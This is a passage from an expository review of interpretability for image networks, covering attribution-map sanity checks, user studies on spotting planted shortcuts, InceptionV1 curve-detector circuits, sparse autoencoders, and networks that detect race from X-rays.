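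Passing the test is weak evidence too. A program that used the parameters to generate random speckle would pass but explain nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the test to networks that find and label objects, and treats it as a basic check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its own maps changed under randomisation and takes this to suggest that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees", which may be true but cannot be established by this test.

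### Planted faults and fifteen attribution methods

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), planted faults in a model's training data, its parameters and the images it received after training. In most tests they compared fifteen attribution methods. Some compute gradients or variants of them. LIME and SHAP alter the image many times and fit a simple formula to the model's outputs. The rest, such as guided backpropagation, change the rules for passing values back through the network.

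| Where the fault was | What they planted | What the maps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Every bird in front of sky, every dog in front of bamboo | Most methods gave credit to the background |
| Training data | Wrong labels on 10 per cent of images | A wrongly labelled image had much the same map as it did with the right label |
| Parameters | Random values in the upper layers | Several methods related to guided backpropagation did not change |
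| Input | Pictures of clothing given to networks trained on other things | Maps looked similar to those from a network trained on clothing |

The network trained on birds and dogs had clearly learned the shortcut, because it was 97 per cent accurate on pictures of sky or bamboo with no animal in them. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that attributed the prediction entirely to the background, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical pictures score 1 and random ones almost 0. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but the other two scored only 0.06 and 0.08.

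With a looser ideal, all fifteen methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. But each method's looser ideal was based partly on that method's own map of the empty background, so a high score mainly shows that adding an animal changed the map little. The conclusion that attribution can reveal this fault seems right for most of the methods and doubtful for two of them.

For the wrongly labelled images, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer could not have used the maps to pick out the bad labels. Maps can also look alike even when their rankings of the pixels are almost unrelated. For the clothing pictures, plain gradients from a network trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits had a visual similarity of 0.70, but the correlation between their rankings of the pixels by importance was 0.001.

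### Would you sell this model?

The same team asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the breeds a model predicted, and attribution maps made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. (SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image.) They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

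Participants rejected a model trained on random labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2. They also rejected a model whose last layer had random parameters, and did not recommend a normal model tested on breeds it had never seen. They mostly cited the models' wrong predictions as their reason and seldom mentioned the maps. This is reasonable, because people can recognize a wrong breed without a map.

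The model that relied on backgrounds was a better test of the maps. Each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles, and the test pictures had the same backgrounds, so the shortcut still gave correct answers. With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for the normal model and 2 for the faulty one. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both, and the average was slightly higher for the faulty model (3.05 against 2.81). Most participants said the faulty model's maps had not highlighted what they expected, but some still recommended the model.

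Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models using attribution maps. This seems slightly too harsh, given the drop from 4 to 2. But the maps may not have caused the drop, because participants could also see that every beagle was standing in a canyon. A group that saw only the photographs and predictions would have separated the two explanations. The researchers also point out that people may rely on predictions here because they can recognise dogs. Someone who cannot read an X-ray would have more difficulty spotting a wrong diagnosis.

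### Confirming a shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagined an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three shortcuts: a tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

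The network for hand X-rays sorted children into age groups, and the planted tag appeared only on the pre-puberty group. To check that the network used the tag, the researchers added it to X-rays that the network had put in other groups and counted how many moved to pre-puberty. They called a network faulty if more than 85 per cent moved and sound if fewer than 10 per cent did. These are their results for the tag, on the same scale of visual similarity:

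| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged X-ray, with an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network's map of a tagged X-ray, with the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Maps from the two networks for an X-ray without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

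A developer who suspects the tag and looks at a tagged X-ray will probably see the tag light up if the network is faulty, but it often lights up when the network is sound too. For plain gradients, the difference between the two cases is only 0.09. Guided backpropagation shows the tag most clearly in both networks, as expected of a method that behaves like an edge detector. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

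TCAV raised fewer false alarms. The user supplies example pictures of a concept, such as hospital tags, and TCAV measures how strongly the network's output depends on that concept. It detected reliance on the tag and the stripes without wrongly flagging sound networks, but it also missed the blur.

Explanations can therefore help to confirm a fault if it is visible and the developer knows where to look. But the researchers had established which networks were faulty more simply, by adding the tag and watching the predictions. A developer who suspects a particular cue can usually do the same, and the resulting account of the network's behaviour does not depend on anyone's reading of a map.

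### Faults that nobody suspects

If the engineer has not thought of tags, she may look only at X-rays without them. On these, three of the four attribution methods produced rather different maps for the faulty network and the sound one, with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.4, which Adebayo and colleagues' own scale counts as weak. Their figures therefore don't quite support their conclusion that the methods would not warn her.

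Still, the engineer has no fault-free copy of the network for comparison, so she cannot know that its maps are unusual, and a map of an X-ray with no tag cannot show the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in reply that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and offers a score for comparing all types of method on this task. Even if a statistical comparison can distinguish the faulty network's explanations from those of a fault-free one, a person looking at one set might not notice anything wrong.

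The 2022 team tested people too. They recruited 200, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and asked them whether they would recommend a dog classifier. They warned some of them about possible shortcuts. One group saw only predictions, and the others also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, or the training images with most influence on the prediction. The table gives the median ratings, again from 1 to 5:

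| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating below the middle of the scale. The researchers describe all the methods as ineffective for people without a warning, but SmoothGrad and TCAV had a small effect on this group, lowering the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3 and leaving the sound model's at 4. These participants became less confident in the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. Influential training images lowered both ratings, so they seem to have made people more doubtful in general.

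Weber (2025), in *Explainability for Embedding AI*, found a similar result with software developers and a model that predicts house prices from tables of data. He altered the income figures in some records and swapped the names of the longitude and number of households columns. Of 21 participants, two found one of these faults with SHAP and one found a fault with LIME. Yet participants generally reported that they understood the model well and were confident in it. This shows that people can feel well informed by an explanation while missing what is wrong, but the study is weak evidence about experienced vision developers, because two thirds of the participants were computer science students and the model did not use images.

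Weber had also surveyed 17 students and professionals about LIME and SHAP. They were evenly split on whether the methods helped understanding, but two thirds saw no benefit for judging how far to trust a model. More experienced respondents were more positive. Weber suggests that they may already know what to look for and use explanations to confirm it. In a larger survey of developers and other users, people with a technical background wanted fewer explanations than others did for ordinary software, but about as many for software that uses AI.

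### How practitioners look for failures

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, interviewed 18 practitioners from 17 organisations. All had worked in machine learning for at least three years, although four had built a vision model only a few times. The interviewers asked each practitioner to take over a model from a fictional intern and decide whether it was ready for use. The intern had trained the model on pictures from the web to name the room in a photograph, which would help blind people understand their surroundings. The interviewers had included several warning signs. One was that web pictures tend to be bright and well composed, unlike snapshots a blind person takes at home.

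Many participants began with the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model mistakes each class for each of the others. They then opened the pictures behind a common mistake and looked for a shared feature. A bedroom that the model had classified as a living room might have an unusual bed, for example. The most experienced participants often left the pictures until last, preferring to try other architectures and training settings first, and one admitted to trying them "dumbly".

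Most participants tested their ideas indirectly, by collecting more pictures or changing a setting, retraining the model and checking whether the score went up. This is slow, and a better score does not confirm the idea behind the change, as with the crossed legs and the shoes. Only three described a more direct test, such as covering part of a picture and seeing whether the prediction changed.

Participants mentioned using almost no explanations other than attribution maps, and they ignored the specialised debugging tools that researchers have published. The one tool they named was TensorBoard, a program that plots the progress of training. A few had never heard of attribution maps but said they wanted something like them. Others wanted summaries, such as a list of the objects that appear in all the misclassified images of dining rooms.

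Those who used the maps did so for four purposes: to look for misleading objects in the data, to judge from the overall shape of the bright areas whether the model had learned anything sensible, to make a last check before release, and to explain the model to clients. One expert took very small bright areas as a sign of overtraining. Balayn and colleagues do not test that rule, and the randomisation results suggest it could fail with some attribution methods.

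None of the participants had a precise way to decide when a model was ready. One wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy because blind people's safety was at stake. Others would compare the model with an existing one, measure how often people disagree about the same pictures, or leave the decision to the client. Participants considered attribution maps late in this decision, if at all. One said, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore."

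This habit saves time, but it can leave shortcuts undiscovered, like the one in He and colleagues' hand network, which did well on its ordinary test. Three quarters of the moderately and highly experienced participants discussed looking for such hidden faults only after the interviewers raised the subject. Using maps to reassure clients is also risky, since a client could find an edge detector's output just as convincing.

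The interviewees described what they would do with an imaginary model, and the researchers had recruited them partly through their own contacts. Practitioners may be more thorough with a model they know, or less thorough when they are short of time. The interviews are still the best evidence here on how people decide that a model is ready, and explanations played only a small part in the decisions that interviewees described.

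### Whether interactive explanations do better

In most of the experiments above, people saw static explanations, often one attribution map per image. This format may partly explain the poor results. A single map cannot show whether the same pattern holds in other images, and the viewer cannot change the image to see what happens.

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, built an interactive tool to explore this. Users could click on a type of mistake in the confusion matrix to see the pictures the model had got wrong in that way, along with their attribution maps. The tool also listed what the model tended to use across many pictures. To make this list, paid workers named what the maps highlighted, and software counted how often each name occurred with each prediction. Users could also search for a particular object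 and look up what an expert would use to recognise each species.

The researchers trained a model to classify ten kinds of bird and planted several faults. All the training pictures of Gila woodpeckers contained a cactus, and no other training pictures did. The pine grosbeaks in training were red males, so the model made mistakes with the yellow females. Eighteen practitioners each had about an hour with the tool. On average they found 3.5 faults and suitable corrections for them, and the best found seven. Some corrections were specific, such as splitting male and female grosbeaks into separate classes.

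This is the most encouraging result for discovering faults that a developer does not already suspect, but the average overstates what participants found unaided. After letting them explore, the researchers brought up four specific failures for discussion. Participants rarely looked for cases where the model was right for a wrong reason without prompting, although some came across one while investigating a visible mistake. The study also had no comparison group with only predictions or static maps. Balayn and colleagues note that participants checked their ideas more often than people in earlier interviews who had no such tool, but those people discussed a different model.

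The tool also led to some mistakes. One participant decided from a few pictures that the model relied too much on colour, found further pictures that seemed to fit, and stopped looking for other faults. Others assumed that whatever a map highlighted in a correctly classified picture must be a good reason for the answer. The list of commonly used objects made it quick to notice something odd, such as a bird classifier using water or a cactus. But the list was based on attribution maps, so it could be no more faithful than they were.

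*Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) compared static and interactive explanations more systematically, with 24 people and a bird identification task. It tested attribution maps, scores for concepts such as "wings", and sets of typical image patches, each in one static and three interactive versions. The interactive versions let users hide the less important parts with a slider, see the name of the bird part under the cursor, or edit the bird and watch the explanation and prediction change.

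Participants liked the version with names best and significantly preferred it to the static one, but there was no significant difference in how well they felt they understood the model. The explanations were mock-ups, and participants had to say which parts of the bird the explanations marked as important rather than find a fault. The study therefore cannot show whether interaction helps developers debug.

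The editable version came closest to the experiments developers use to test an idea, but half the participants found it overwhelming. The bird had six parts to change, with two options for each, which made 64 possible pictures. In 61 of 72 trials, people dealt with this by changing one part at a time and restoring it before trying the next. Six participants used the edits to correct their misreading of a static explanation.

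## InceptionV1: reading the features and circuits inside a vision network

An attribution map is quick to make, but it only marks places in a picture and doesn't show what the network does with them. From 2018, a small team at OpenAI tried a much slower approach on a single network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. They studied its units one at a time, worked out what each responded to, and then read the weights between them. InceptionV1 dates from 2014 and sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large public collection that includes over a hundred kinds of dog. The network has 6.8 million parameters, and the largest Sapiens2 model has about 700 times as many.

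Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that features are the basic parts of a network, that the weights between them form circuits, and that similar features and circuits turn up in different networks. They called these claims speculative. A unit in InceptionV1 is a small calculation that the network repeats at every position in the picture. It multiplies the outputs of units in the previous layer by weights, adds the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. A feature may correspond to one unit or to a combination of several.

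### Ten units that respond to curves

The team's best-studied case is a family of ten units in an early layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curves of a particular orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels. Nobody designed them, and training rewarded the network only for naming the right category.

One piece of evidence comes from feature visualisation, which makes a picture that a unit responds to as strongly as possible. The software starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels:

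x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x,

where x is the picture, a(x) the unit's output and η the size of the step. Training adjusts the parameters to suit the pictures, whereas here the parameters stay fixed and the picture changes. For the curve units, the result was always a picture of curves, even when the software also rewarded variety. Olah and colleagues count this as causal evidence, since everything in the picture is there because it raised the unit's output. But the picture shows only what produces an extreme response. The same unit might respond weakly to something quite different.

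*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) therefore examined how one of the ten detectors, unit 379, responds to ordinary photographs. It was active in 11 per cent of cases. Without seeing the unit's output, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation, and patches with no curve. When the unit responded strongly, the patch nearly always showed a curve in the expected orientation.

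Strong responses are very rare, however, so the team also weighted each response by its size. A unit that outputs 1 on ninety patches and 30 on three gets 90 of its total output from each group. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of unit 379's output. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. They made pictures of what earlier units had contributed on those patches, saw faint curves in many of the pictures, and suggested that the unit detects curves better than a person does. That may be right, but the earlier units are largely line and curve detectors, so pictures of their contributions will tend to contain curves. Having a second person label the same patches would have been a more independent check.

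Drawn curves gave clearer results because the team could vary one property at a time. The best drawings raised the unit's output 24 standard deviations above its average. Colour and brightness made little difference, and sharp corners produced weaker responses than rounded ones. When the team rotated photographs of curves, one unit's response faded as the response of the next unit in the family grew. Barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the output by several standard deviations, and the team described the curve detectors as fragile. Even a correct description of what a unit detects may therefore fail to predict its output on a particular image.

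### Reading the weights

The rest of the evidence comes from the weights. The layer before mixed3b contains simpler curve detectors, and a five-by-five grid of weights connects each of them to each full curve detector in mixed3b. If the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid trace out the curve, so the full detector in effect responds to short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. If the orientations are opposed, the weights along the curve are negative. Later layers use the curve detectors as one would expect, to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

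Two layers earlier in the chain, the network builds very small curves out of edges. An invented example shows how this can work. Imagine a detector for an arch that looks at three neighbouring positions. At each position, three edge detectors output 1 if they find an edge that rises to the right, is flat, or falls to the right, and 0 otherwise. The arch detector has these weights:

| Edge | Left position | Middle position | Right position |
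|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Flat | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Falling | −1 | 0 | +1 |

It adds up the weights of the edges that are present, subtracts 1.5, and outputs zero if the result is negative.

| Picture | Edges from left to right | Sum of weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | Rising, flat, falling | 3 | 1.5 |
| Arch with its left end flattened | Flat, flat, falling | 2 | 0.5 |
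| Corner pointing up | Rising, none, falling | 2 | 0.5 |
| Flat line | Flat, flat, flat | 1 | 0 |
| Sloping line | Rising, rising, rising | 0 | 0 |
| Bowl | Falling, flat, rising | −1 | 0 |

A developer can read the weights as a rule that adds to the output for an edge that rises, levels off and falls, and subtracts for edges that run the other way. The developer can test this reading by setting the weight for a falling edge on the right to zero, which should reduce the output for the arch from 1.5 to 0.5. If it doesn't, the developer has misread the circuit.

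The real weights are messier, and Olah and colleagues mention many smaller ones whose role they do not understand. Their five-by-five grids also merge two steps of the network and ignore an operation between them. To check that they had found the important part, they wrote their own version. Olah's slides for a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors, without any training. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared these handmade detectors with the originals on drawn curves of many radii and orientations, and found that they responded in approximately the same way.

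This result is much stronger than any from the Kinect's forest, where a person could read each test but nobody could extract a short rule for finding a knee. It shows that the team's written rule is enough to detect curves. But the drawings contain only curves, so agreement on them cannot by itself show that the original units do nothing besides detect curves.

InceptionV1 has separate units for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and later units combine the two. Olah's slides also report that when the team removed a unit for right-facing heads and necks from the trained network, the network began to misclassify animals facing right. This connects an internal part to a particular kind of mistake, as the developers in the crossed-legs example would want to do.

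### Three thousand units out of ten thousand

Olah estimated in 2020 that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", including around 80 per cent of those in the first five layers. Another research group counts about 7,000 units in the same network, so the share understood might be 30 or 43 per cent, depending on which units one counts.

The depth of this understanding varies. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* (Olah and colleagues, 2020) sorts the first 1,056 units into families, such as line detectors, fur detectors and colour contrast detectors. It warns that some families are just categories of convenience, and that many units had received only a few minutes of attention. Cammarata and colleagues studied the ten units of the curve family much more closely. They expected this to take a week, but it took months. They say they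 grasped the basics at first glance and spent the extra time on detail, so a complete survey need not be that slow. Even so, at one working day per unit, the 7,000 units that the tour did not cover would take one person about 30 years.

Olah said that no human being understood any non-trivial neural network. InceptionV1 was already old when the team began studying it, but some of the work should carry over to other networks if similar features recur in them. The team had seen curve detectors in three other image classifiers and in networks trained to recognise places, but called this evidence anecdotal.

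### Can people read the pictures?

Researchers who spend only a few minutes on a unit mostly rely on its feature picture and the photographs that activate it most. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether such images let people predict what a unit will do.

In each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. These were either photographs or feature pictures. The participant then saw two new photographs and had to pick the one that activated the unit more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The researchers tested 767 units from nine networks, with about 30 people per unit. They collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

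Networks were no easier to read when they were larger or trained on more images. The researchers had thought size might help, because a network with more units might not have to use one unit for several purposes. The networks ranged from InceptionV1 to one with 89 million parameters, and the training sets from one million images to 400 million. With photographs as the explanation, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to read than InceptionV1. Two recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse. Feature pictures helped people less than photographs did in every network where the researchers compared them.

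The 80 per cent also came from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs were the ones in ImageNet that activated the unit most and least. The researchers repeated the test with less extreme photographs on two networks, an ordinary classifier and one trained by CLIP, a method that learns from pictures paired with captions. Accuracy fell sharply even when the photographs were chosen at the 99th percentile of activation, and with feature pictures it fell almost to chance. Most of a unit's activations are less extreme than that, so people who had seen its most extreme examples still understood rather little of its usual behaviour.

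The participants were paid online workers who had a few pictures and no access to the weights. Their scores are therefore weak evidence about unit 379, which the OpenAI team studied in several ways for months. The scores are more relevant to units the team classified in a few minutes, though a researcher who has looked at thousands of units presumably reads such pictures better than a beginner.

### A feather detector that draws doughnuts

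Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that feature visualisation can be completely wrong about what a unit responds to. They altered InceptionV1 so that one unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut.

Their trick relies on a small added classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture. It can tell them apart with 99.5 per cent accuracy, because feature visualisation starts from noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph. If D is the output of a unit that detects doughnuts, F the output of one that detects feathers, and k a large number, one can write the output of the deceptive unit as

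A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)).

With k = 100 and invented outputs, it works like this:

| Input | E | D | F | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a doughnut | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Synthetic picture of feathers | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Synthetic picture of a doughnut | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Feature visualisation looks for a picture that strongly activates a unit, and it uses only synthetic pictures. Geirhos and colleagues built a unit that responds normally to photographs but responds to synthetic pictures according to how much they resemble a doughnut, so feature visualisation produces a doughnut whatever the unit detects in photographs. When they replaced every unit in the last layer with units that treat synthetic pictures differently, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In a different network, they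 made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same picture without changing its accuracy. A company could in principle use such methods to hide something from an auditor, although the researchers doubt that this is often plausible.

Geirhos and colleagues also examined the more important case of networks that nobody has tampered with. They reasoned that a good feature picture of "cat" should activate much the same units as a photograph of a cat, but found that feature pictures mostly take different paths through the network. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a feature picture is reliable without already knowing a good deal about the network.

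They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This seems too strong as a general statement, since a picture can take an unusual path through the network and still correctly show what a unit responds to. They themselves call the pictures a useful tool. The objection is serious for a unit that someone has named mainly from its picture. It only slightly weakens the case for the curve detectors, because the photographs, drawings and weights all support the same reading without any feature picture.

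### Units that respond to cats and cars

Units that respond to unrelated things would be hard to interpret with this method even if the feature pictures were perfect. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its feature pictures contain whiskers, fur and shiny bonnets, so it is not responding to a subtle quality that cats and cars share.

Units that respond to several different things make the weights hard to read. A weight between a wheel detector and a car detector is easy to interpret. But if two connected units each respond to five different things, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from its value which of them matter.

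Olah and colleagues found a case that suggests why mixed units arise. In a middle layer, one unit detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, instead of having its own car detector. The researchers call this superposition and suspect that it lets a network represent more features than it has units. It works as long as features that share units rarely appear together.

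### Separating mixed features

If a feature is spread over several units, studying units one at a time will miss it. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find such features. It takes the outputs x of all the units in a layer at one position and rebuilds them as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction (a fixed combination of units) and each fᵢ is zero or a positive strength. There are more directions than units. Training minimises the error of this reconstruction plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), which pushes the autoencoder to explain each input with few active features.

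Suppose a layer has two units, and the autoencoder has learned three directions: dog (1, 0), cat (0, 1) and car (0.6, 0.8). If the units output 3 and 4, the autoencoder could encode them as a dog of strength 3 and a cat of strength 4, or as a car of strength 5. Both reconstruct the outputs exactly, but the penalty is 7λ for the dog and cat and 5λ for the car, so training favours the car. That encoding would be wrong if the image contained a dog and a cat.

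In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to the network the OpenAI team had studied. She trained autoencoders on its first five layers, with two to eight times as many features as the layers had units. She identified the features using feature pictures, drawn curves, and photographs that activated them to different degrees.

Some features explained units that had previously been hard to interpret. The guided tour could not categorise one early unit, but Gorton's autoencoder split it into several features for changes in brightness, colour contrasts and kinds of edge. Another unit responded to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The autoencoder divided it into a general boundary detector and one for fur.

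Gorton also found new curve detectors, even though these were already the most thoroughly studied family in the most thoroughly studied vision network. Olah and colleagues had written that the family covers the full range of orientations, but Cammarata and colleagues noticed gaps in their plots, two of them large. Several of Gorton's features respond to curves at the missing angles. The network apparently represents those curves through combinations of units, which is why months of studying single units had not revealed them.

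Her most striking example is a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into a feature for each orientation, plus a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty. The feature for both orientations shrank, and the single-orientation features grew. This supports her suspicion, but it also means the features found in a network depend partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

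Gorton presents the paper as a very early report. She believes her examples are representative but does not try to show this systematically. She also does not remove any of the new features to see whether the network's outputs change.

### Removing features from an aircraft classifier

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026), which began as an undergraduate project, includes that step. Sharma trained a small version of ConvNeXt, one of the designs that did slightly worse than InceptionV1 in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiment, to tell apart 70 families of aircraft. It reached 92.2 per cent accuracy. Sharma then trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the network's last stage, which represents each of 49 patches of the picture with 768 numbers.

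Several features corresponded to parts of an aircraft, such as cockpits, fuselage windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. Others did not match parts as neatly. One responded mainly to rear landing gear but sometimes to engines, and only on the Boeing 737. The pictures that activate it are not enough to determine whether it detects landing gear or 737s. The difference matters for predicting how the classifier would handle a 737 photographed with its wheels up.

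Sharma chose eight features and tested them in two ways. First, he blurred the patch of the picture where the feature was active and compared the effect with that of blurring a random patch. Second, he set the feature to zero inside the autoencoder, rebuilt the 768 numbers, and ran the rest of the network. Because rebuilding the numbers introduces small errors, he also ran the network on a reconstruction with every feature left in. As another comparison, he set a random feature to zero. This may be a weak control, since most features are inactive on any given patch, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing.

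He concludes that the features are only partly interpretable and that the information behind a prediction is often spread over several patches and features. He tested only eight features that he could already make sense of, each on only the 50 patches that activated it most. The other 8,184 features may be harder to name or matter less.

### A perfect match that never fires

Researchers also need to know whether the autoencoder has recovered the features that the model really uses. Nobody knows the true features of a real vision network, so Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy model with 22 known features represented by eight units. Bal trained autoencoders on it and, following common practice, counted a feature as recovered if a learned direction closely matched the true one.

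He then tested what each matching direction did. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 recovered features were causally inert, meaning the matching entry was never active when the feature was present, so removing it had no effect. In a poorly trained one, 17 of 22 were inert, even though some of these had matched the true direction almost perfectly.

This can happen when the model stores two features as opposites along a single line. Suppose one feature raises the activity along that line to +5, and the autoencoder has an entry that points the opposite way. The usual score ignores the sign, so it counts the entry as a perfect match. But the activity along the entry's direction is −5, and since strengths cannot be negative, the entry outputs zero. A developer who watched this entry would never see the feature. They could still change the model's output by pushing its activity along that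 line, so a successful intervention does not prove that the entry is good for monitoring.

Bal's evidence comes from a toy model and, on a small scale, from the language model GPT-2, where one of seven recovered features was inert. The rate in a vision network could be very different. Gorton and Sharma are also less likely to have this problem, because they chose features by looking at what activates them, which would have excluded any feature that never fires. But an active feature may still not affect the network's answer. Sharma tested for this effect in eight features and Gorton in none.

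### Circuits in pose estimators

Nobody seems to have published this kind of account for a pose estimator. A search of work since 2025 found no feature or circuit analysis of one, although it could have missed older papers, unpublished work inside companies, and studies that use different terms. The closest example is the 2014 body pose network whose developers found units for heads, shoulders and arms, but a list of what units respond to doesn't show how they work together in a circuit.

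Pose estimators may not be especially difficult to interpret. Many begin with an image network much like a classifier, so they may well contain curve detectors too. Some also end with a simple step, such as the single layer of weighted sums in the smallest ViTPose++ model. If an autoencoder split that layer's input into features, researchers could easily calculate each feature's contribution to a keypoint's score by multiplying the feature's strength by the effect of its direction on the score.

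For the man with crossed legs, the developers might find that a feature active on his turned shoe contributes 0.30 of the 0.52 score on the wrong side. Silencing that feature should then lower the score to 0.22 and move the keypoint to the correct knee. If it did, they would know which feature caused the mistake, but they would still have to trace the feature back through the earlier layers to find out why the shoe activated it.

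## Medical image networks that detect race and sex by unknown cues

Some medical image networks have puzzled their developers even when their answers are correct. One kind can detect a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, and another can detect a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, at the back of the eye. Specialists who read these images are not known to be able to do either, so the developers could not ask an expert which cues the networks were using.

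### Race from nine collections of scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race from hospital scans. They regard race as a social category, not a biological one. They included only Asian, Black and White patients, because other groups were too small or the hospitals had recorded them inconsistently.

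Three of their nine collections (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and one from Emory University) contain over 220,000 chest X-rays each. The other six contain mammograms, X-rays of hands and necks, and chest CT scans. The researchers measured success by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For Black patients, this is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient of another race. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

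| Scans | AUC for Black patients, same collection | AUC, a different collection |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87 to 0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.92 | |
| Hand X-rays | 0.91 | |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | |

The hand figure is the least certain, because it comes from only 691 patients and another table in the same article gives 0.87. The chest X-ray results are very reliable. A network trained at one hospital did almost as well on another's images, so it cannot have depended on a quirk of one hospital, such as a printed tag. It could still have depended on practices that American hospitals share.

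### Ruling out one cue at a time

Gichoya and colleagues listed the cues they thought might explain how the network detected race, then tested each one. They tried to predict race from some cues alone, and removed others to check whether the network could still detect race.

| Candidate cue | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Predict race from it alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Predict race from it alone | 0.54 |
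| Breast density and age | Predict race from both | 0.61 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.57 and 0.61 |
| Disease | Run the network on X-rays with no finding | 0.94 |
| Bone density | Clip the brightest parts of the image, where bone shows | 0.94 and 0.96 |
| Average brightness of tissue | Predict race from it alone | 0.50 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | Predict race from all of them | 0.65 |

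Predictions of race from the cues alone never scored above 0.65, but the networks still scored 0.94 to 0.96 on X-rays with no finding or with the brightest parts clipped. The network also did about equally well for men and women, across age groups, and when all its training images came from one machine or one hospital site.

The abstract concludes that the ability is "not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates for race". The discussion is more careful, allowing that a combination of these and other features could be partly responsible. The tests support the more careful version, because weak cues can add up. Suppose a cue follows a bell curve with the same spread in two groups, and the group averages differ by d standard deviations. Then

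AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and independent cues combine by adding their values of d². An AUC of 0.61 corresponds to d = 0.395, and 0.97 to d = 2.66. Since 2.66² is about 45 times 0.395², some 45 independent cues, each no better than the list of diagnoses, would be enough. Real cues overlap, so it would take more of them, but an X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels in which to find them. The hospital's list of diagnoses is also a crude summary of what an image shows about someone's health.

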